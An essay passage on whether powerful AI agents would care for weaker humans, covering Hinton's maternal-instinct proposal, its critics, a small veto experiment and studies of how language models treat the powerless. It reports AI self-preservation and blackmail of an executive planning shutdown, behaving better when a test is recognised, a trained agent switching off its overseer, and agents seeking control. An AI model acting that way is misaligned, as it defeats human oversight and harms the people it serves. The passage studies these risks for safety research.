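Kinship did more than any other cause to connect weak humans to strong ones. AI agents would have no human relatives, but they might have something like relatives among themselves. Two copies of a program are more alike than identical twins, and a program that helped its copies could spread for much the same reason that genes for helping siblings do. So kinship might be stronger among AI agents than among people, while excluding humans.

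At the July workshop, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed the relationship between parent and child as a model for beings of very unequal power. Humans made the AI agents, so humans would be the parents, but the children would be the stronger party. Human parents usually love their children because evolution favoured parents who did, and nothing similar has made AI systems attached to humans. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has proposed deliberately building such an attachment into AI systems.

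AI agents would also lack a human childhood, but this matters less, because having been children was not enough to make human adults protect children. The agents would have been dependent in a different way, while people trained them and could switch them off. An agent that remembered this might sympathise with the weak, but it might also resent the people who had controlled it.

The risk of becoming disabled gives selfish humans a reason to insure one another. An AI agent could not become human, but it could become weak if newer models overtook it or it lost the computers it runs on. A cautious agent might therefore favour a rule that the strong must look after agents that have fallen behind, although an agent that can store a copy of itself may not want much insurance. If the rule covered every weaker being, it would protect humans too. But covering only AI agents would take fewer resources,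 and no AI agent would ever need the protection given to humans. Humans would be in the position of someone born with a profound disability, who is already disabled when the insurance begins.

Silvers and Francis's argument about trust seems to carry over better, but it would be weaker if AI agents could inspect one another's code and thoughts, as Millidge thinks they might. People watch how a man treats his carthorse because they can't see into his mind. Similarly, an AI agent that saw another break its promises to humans would have reason to wonder how that agent treats weaker AI agents. But if it could inspect the other agent directly, it could find out without caring how that agent treats humans.

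### Usefulness, wealth and moral argument

The expectation of future work protected children better than disabled people, and it would do little for humans in an AI society. A government recovers the cost of a child's schooling only if the child later earns a wage it can tax, and a machine may do that job for less. If so, their future work would protect human children no better than it protects people who will never be able to work. Kulveit and colleagues expect investment in education and training to shrink well before the machines arrive, because neither employers nor students want to pay for skills that may soon be worthless.

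Past contribution is a more promising reason for AI agents to protect humans. People in most societies feel they owe something to those who have finished working, and humans could claim to be owed something for having founded the AI economy. That claim would matter to an agent that believed in returning favours. But today's pensioners can also vote, so it is hard to know how well they would be treated out of gratitude alone.

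Buchanan and Powell think concern for outsiders spreads when people are rich and safe. An AI society might be very rich, and its members need not fear, as humans do, that strangers carry disease. But wealth makes people generous only if they have some left over. In the earlier example, a rich band of twenty foragers gathered sixty baskets of food a day and had forty to spare. If the land never yields more than sixty baskets a day, a band that can copy its members overnight will soon have sixty foragers and nothing to spare. AI agents can multiply much faster than people, so their society could be rich in total while each agent had barely enough to keep running.

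Humans might also threaten the agents' safety as long as they could switch the agents off. Epoch AI discusses giving people capital that they could turn off, much as striking workers withdraw their labour. This would restore some of people's leverage, but it might also make them look dangerous to the agents, and Buchanan and Powell's theory predicts less concern for a group that looks dangerous.

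Moral argument is the cause most likely to carry over to AI agents. Large language models, the systems behind most current AI agents, learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including abolitionist sermons, the Convention on the Rights of the Child and Kittay's account of her daughter. Millidge argues that this gives them a strong grasp of human values from the start, and that teaching them kindness as an idea is much easier than copying the brain chemistry behind it. Humans could also keep arguing for their own protection, unlike people with profound disabilities, who needed others to argue for them.

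But an agent can understand a value without acting on it, as a con artist understands honesty. Human writing also includes Holmes's opinion upholding the forced sterilisation of Carrie Buck, and Binding and Hoche's defence of killing people they thought useless. An AI agent that learned from how humans treat weaker species, rather than from what they say about the weak, would learn that humans still raise and kill animals for meat on a large scale. Good values also might not last if agents without them grew faster.

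Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the AI research organisation Transluce, proposed at the July workshop that people improve this inheritance by publishing many examples of AI systems behaving well, so that future models learn from them as children learn from moral fables. This could make concern for humans more common among AI agents at the start, but it would not reduce what the agents give up when they act on it.

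### Acting while humans still have power

Humans can write the laws and influence the values of AI agents before they lose power, an advantage that children and disabled people in this history did not have as groups. Similarly, a man who learns that he has early dementia can choose a guardian and sign instructions while he still understands them, whereas someone born with a profound disability never gets that chance.

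Research on oil suggests that acting early helps. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic avoided the damage. Norway fits this pattern. The parallel with AI is imperfect because Norwegians could still vote out a government that stole the oil money. Humans who had handed the army and the courts to AI agents could rely only on their earlier instructions and the agents' willingness to follow them.

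Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring people's loss of influence while they can still reverse it, for example by tracking how many major company decisions AI systems make. They also want limits on how much influence AI systems can accumulate, and stronger human control over important institutions. But they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* describes the best available plan as basically "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

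People who want to use the head start also disagree about how. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require someone to restrain the most ruthless competitors, though the amount of central control this might take frightens him. Drago and Laine want technical defences against catastrophe instead, because they believe locking down AI and concentrating it in a few hands is the most likely way to leave everyone else powerless.

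## Building care for weaker beings into AI systems

Hinton does not expect humans to keep control of AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, so he wants developers to make those systems care about people. He presented the idea at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He predicted that any smart AI agent would soon try to stay alive and get more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He said plans to keep such agents submissive are "not going to work" because the agents will find ways around them (Egan, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*). The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, so he concluded that AI needs something like maternal instincts.

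A baby controls its mother only loosely, since it cannot punish or pay her, and its crying gets her out of bed mainly because she cares about it. Hinton is in effect proposing that AI systems' concern for humans make up for the bargaining power humans lose. But a mother's concern is for her own child, so it counts under A in the accounting rule. Humans in an AI society would need powerful agents to care about every human, and that concern counts under W.

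Hinton expects the instinct to last once an AI system has it. He thinks a mother would refuse a pill that stopped her caring about her baby, because she doesn't want the baby to die, and that most caring AI systems would keep their instincts for the same reason. He repeated his proposal in Toronto in 2026 and said that only caring systems could protect people from rogue ones, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. He called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far".

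Hinton does not claim to know how to build an AI system with maternal instincts (Shibu, 2025, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Says Artificial Intelligence Needs Programming With ‘Maternal Instincts’*). When someone asked him in November 2025 whether work on one had begun, he answered "Not really" (Balogh, 2026, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*).

### What makes a mammal care for its young

A female rat that has never given birth usually avoids pups or attacks them. During pregnancy, hormones act on the medial preoptic area of her brain, and by the time her pups are born she finds them rewarding and gathers them into the nest. But even a rat that has never been pregnant will usually start looking after pups if she lives with them for about a week.

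Contact seems to matter in humans too. Sarah Hrdy tested her saliva after meeting her newborn grandson and found that her level of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, had risen by 63%. Her husband's rose by 26% at his first meeting and by 63% several days later, according to National Geographic (2018). These measurements come from only two people, but they fit Hrdy's view that giving birth does not automatically make a woman ready to nurture, and that other people can become ready too.

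Mammals care for their young because doing so spread their genes, but a mother cannot detect genes and has to rely on cues. Rat pups cannot wander between nests, so a rat does not need to recognise her own and will raise pups that researchers have swapped in. Lambs mix in a herd, so a ewe learns her lamb's smell at birth and turns other lambs away, as Emotion Researcher's *Brain Circuits for Parental Behavior and Love* explains. Cues can mislead, as when a reed warbler feeds a cuckoo chick several times its own size.

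| What produces care in mammals | Nearest counterpart in AI training |
|---|---|
| Hormones make the young rewarding | Developers change what the training rewards |
| Cries, smells and faces trigger care | A model learns to recognise people in need |
| Contact strengthens the bond | Further training on examples of caring for people |
| Neglectful parents leave fewer descendants | None, unless humans choose which models to copy |

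Training a language model on human preferences may not make it care about people as a mother cares about her newborn. Developers commonly ask people to compare a model's answers, then adjust the model to give more of the kind those people prefer. These people have power over the model, whereas a newborn has none over its mother. The training may therefore teach the model to please whoever controls the scores, which would look much like concern for people only while people controlled the scores.

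The last row matters more in the long run. Natural selection keeps neglect rare among ewes without enforcement, but an AI agent that neglects humans could make as many copies of itself as one that looks after them, or more. Humans can select against neglect by deciding which models to copy, but only while they still control that decision.

### Objections to the maternal model

The philosopher Paul Thagard argues that maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. Boran (2026) agrees in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, and adds that a machine that only simulates caring may stop when its incentives change.

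Biology doesn't guarantee care either, since human mothers with little support have often abandoned newborns. Humans would need a powerful agent to keep protecting them even when this requires sacrifice, and a machine might do that without feeling anything. Thagard's point is stronger as a warning about evidence. When a woman comforts a crying child, her words are a fairly good sign that she cares, partly because we know that people with brains like ours usually do. A language model learned its comforting words from people, so the same words are much weaker evidence that it cares.

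Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic. He called Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI", according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. LeCun (2024) had already presented that approach at Harvard, in *Objective-Driven AI*, as a way to make AI steerable and safe. In his design, a system can act only to achieve the objectives people give it, within built-in guardrails. These guardrails, which he compares to animal instincts, include empathy and subservience to humans, along with many simple rules, such as not running people over.

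Hinton and LeCun disagree about subservience. Hinton expects a smarter system to escape it, but he hopes that a system that really cares about people would not want to stop caring. LeCun's guardrails need to hold even if the system would rather not have them.

LeCun also points out that parental instincts lead people and many animals to nurture helpless creatures of other species, including some they might otherwise eat. This is the nearest thing in nature to what Hinton wants, but it is unreliable, since a farmer's daughter may bottle-feed an orphaned lamb and still eat other lambs.

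Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and longtime friend of Hinton's, disagreed publicly with his framing. Boran reports that she called for "human-centred AI" that preserves people's dignity and agency. In an interview with Science Friday that was not about Hinton's proposal, Li described AI as a tool that people make and have a responsibility to use properly. This is sensible advice while people control AI, but her position does not answer Hinton's question of what would protect them once they no longer do. Her concern for agency is still an objection to his framing, because babies have very little agency and an adult might not want to live like a baby, even with an excellent mother.

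Boran's main objection is that the proposal is sexist, though perhaps not intentionally. She thinks it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women. A defender can drop the word "maternal" without weakening the proposal much. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has suggested that AI researchers learn from caregivers of all kinds, including grandparents, babysitters and preschool teachers. Teachers may be a better model than mothers because they look after children who are not their own, have supervisors and can lose their jobs.

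### A carer nobody can dismiss

Hinton sees it as an advantage that a mother, unlike an assistant, can't be dismissed. Boran quotes him as saying "you can't fire your mother". Many disabled people would find that alarming, because their problem was often a carer they could not dismiss.

Parents fail often enough to make this a practical worry. American child-protection agencies identify roughly 550,000 abused or neglected children a year, under 1% of the country's children, though many cases are never discovered. A parent harmed most of the identified children, and about 2,000 children die of abuse or neglect each year. But parents mostly fail independently of one another, and someone stronger can step in, as a New York court did for Mary Ellen Wilson.

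Copies of one AI model would share its faults. Suppose a million children each have a mother with a 1% chance of failing her child. About 10,000 children will be in danger, and other adults can take them in. Now suppose copies of a single model look after a million people, and the model has a 1% chance of a hidden fault. The expected number of people in danger is the same, but there is a 1% chance that all million are in danger at once, with no one stronger to help them.

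A carer can also do harm while still caring. In 2008 a California court placed the singer Britney Spears under a conservatorship, which gave her father control of her money and much of her life. She continued to release albums and performed a long run of shows in Las Vegas, but she could not choose her own lawyer until 2021, a few months before a judge ended the arrangement. An AI guardian that cared only about people's safety might similarly stop them from driving, climbing or living alone. Hinton wrote on one of his slides in Toronto that AI should want humans to realise "their full but rather limited potential", but a guardian of this kind would decide what that potential was. Humans would also stay weaker than the AI permanently, so they would not outgrow its authority as children outgrow their mothers'.

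Hinton could answer that a good mother also cares about her child's freedom, so a well-designed AI would too. He could add that life under an overprotective guardian is better than extinction. Both replies are reasonable, but the disability movement's case against relying on charity still applies, because well-meaning people ran many of the institutions that became places of custody. A ward needs to be able to complain to someone who can overrule the guardian. Among humans that is usually a judge, but in an AI society it would probably have to be another AI agent, which would need some reason to take the human's side.

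### An experiment with small networks

Balogh has made a first attempt at the technical problem, using small neural networks in a simple simulated world. Two people called Anna and Béla become thirsty, and a program has two steps to bring each of them water. It earns 3 points for bringing clean water and a separate reward for working on its own task. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and replacing it takes a step.

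Balogh calls this program the child. During training, a second program, the mother, blocks its harmful choices and teaches it to score each action by the harm that could follow. Balogh then removes the mother, introduces new people and raises the reward for the child's own task.

He proves that a program whose goals and inputs do not depend on what happens to other people will learn the same behaviour whether or not its actions hurt them. Care therefore has to come from outside the program's own reward. This counts against the hope that an agent will learn to care about people simply by becoming better at its own tasks.

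A penalty for harm, like W in the accounting rule, protects the weak only until protecting them means giving up too much. Suppose the program loses 10 points for ignoring a thirsty person and earns 3 for helping. It will ignore the person once its own task earns more than 13 points. Balogh uses a veto instead. If at least one available action has an acceptable score, the program cannot choose an action with an unacceptable one, however much it would earn.

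The scores also have to account for later steps. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, the program needs one step to replace the water and one to serve it. The veto therefore allows only replacing the water at once, even though spending a step on the program's own task would hurt nobody immediately. When Balogh removed this lookahead, the program missed requests it could have met.

With the full method, the program caused no avoidable harm in 486 trial episodes. In a second simulated world, where it had to choose what to say to someone, it completed all 270 episodes without a harmful word. In an earlier, failed attempt, Balogh trained the mother only on situations that the child's current behaviour produced. Her visible error was about one in a million, which hid her poor judgement about unfamiliar cases. Across all possible situations and actions, her error was between 13% and 27%.

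The experiment is a long way from what Hinton wants. Balogh defined harm in advance, sorted the program's choices into 27 types and kept the veto out of the program's reach. A superintelligent agent might be able to remove a veto, and Balogh has not shown in general whether it would choose to keep one. In a version where the child could switch the mother off during training, the child did better by doing so if the reward for caring was too small relative to its own.

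### How language models treat those who cannot repay them

Language models are closer to the AI agents that companies now use, but it is harder to tell why they behave as they do. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues (2024) had two ChatGPT models play this and several other games, and found that where the models differed from typical human players, they tended to be more generous. The older model gave away more when it was told of an observer or asked to explain its choice.

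That result could reflect concern for the other player, an effort to look good, or a habit learned from text. Human writing contains many descriptions of this game, and most treat an even split as fair. The money was also imaginary, so the models lost nothing by giving it away, which makes their generosity weak evidence of concern.

Models may also behave better when they appear to recognise a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the AI company Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, where some blackmailed an executive who planned to shut them down. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did so in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. The executive was a threat to the model, so the experiment is weak evidence of how models treat the powerless, but it is a reason to distrust kindness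 that a model shows in an obvious test.

Animals are a better test, because they can neither repay a model nor complain about it. Monika Jotautaitė and colleagues (2025) found that language models could recognise statements that discriminated against animals but rarely condemned them. When the models had to choose whom to save, they tended to favour a more capable animal over a less capable human. The researchers cautiously interpreted this as a sign that the models gave weight to mental capacity. If so, the standard is subject-centred, but it would rank people with profound intellectual disabilities low, and an AI agent that applied it consistently might rank all humans below other AI agents.

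Simulated societies have mostly contained members of roughly equal strength. Giorgio Piatti and colleagues (2024) had five language-model agents share a resource, such as a lake where they decided each month how many fish to catch. Most of the models soon used the resource up. Even the best model kept it going in fewer than 54% of runs, averaged over three scenarios: a fishery, a pasture and a polluted river. Any of the five agents could ruin the resource for the others, so all had leverage. Zhou Ziheng and colleagues (2025) simulated the evolution of morality in bands of hunter-gatherers, with language models playing the members. The researchers gave each agent a moral outlook, from selfishness to concern for everyone, and watched which agents prospered. This can show when kindness survives, but not whether a model would be kind without instructions.

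None of these experiments isolates concern for the powerless. A better one would give an agent ordinary work, such as managing appointments for a clinic, in which helping a patient uses up time that the agent needs for a task it gets scored on. Researchers would vary at random whether the patient could retaliate and whether anyone else would find out. The results might look like this:

| Can the patient retaliate? | Would others find out? | Runs in which the agent helps |
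|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90% |
| No | Yes | 70% |
| No | No | 40% |

In this invented case, fear of retaliation accounts for 20 percentage points of the help and reputation for 30. The other 40 could come from concern or from habit. To separate these, researchers could include cases where the usual kind act would harm the patient, such as giving water when the water is poisoned. An agent acting from habit would still give the water, while one that responds to the patient's welfare would look for another way to help.

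Researchers could then make the agent give up more to help, and train it further on tasks unrelated to care. If help for patients who cannot retaliate fell from 40% of runs to 5%, the agent's concern would be too weak to protect anyone whose care required a large sacrifice. The test would also work only if the agent could not tell it was in an experiment, which is becoming harder to arrange as models improve.
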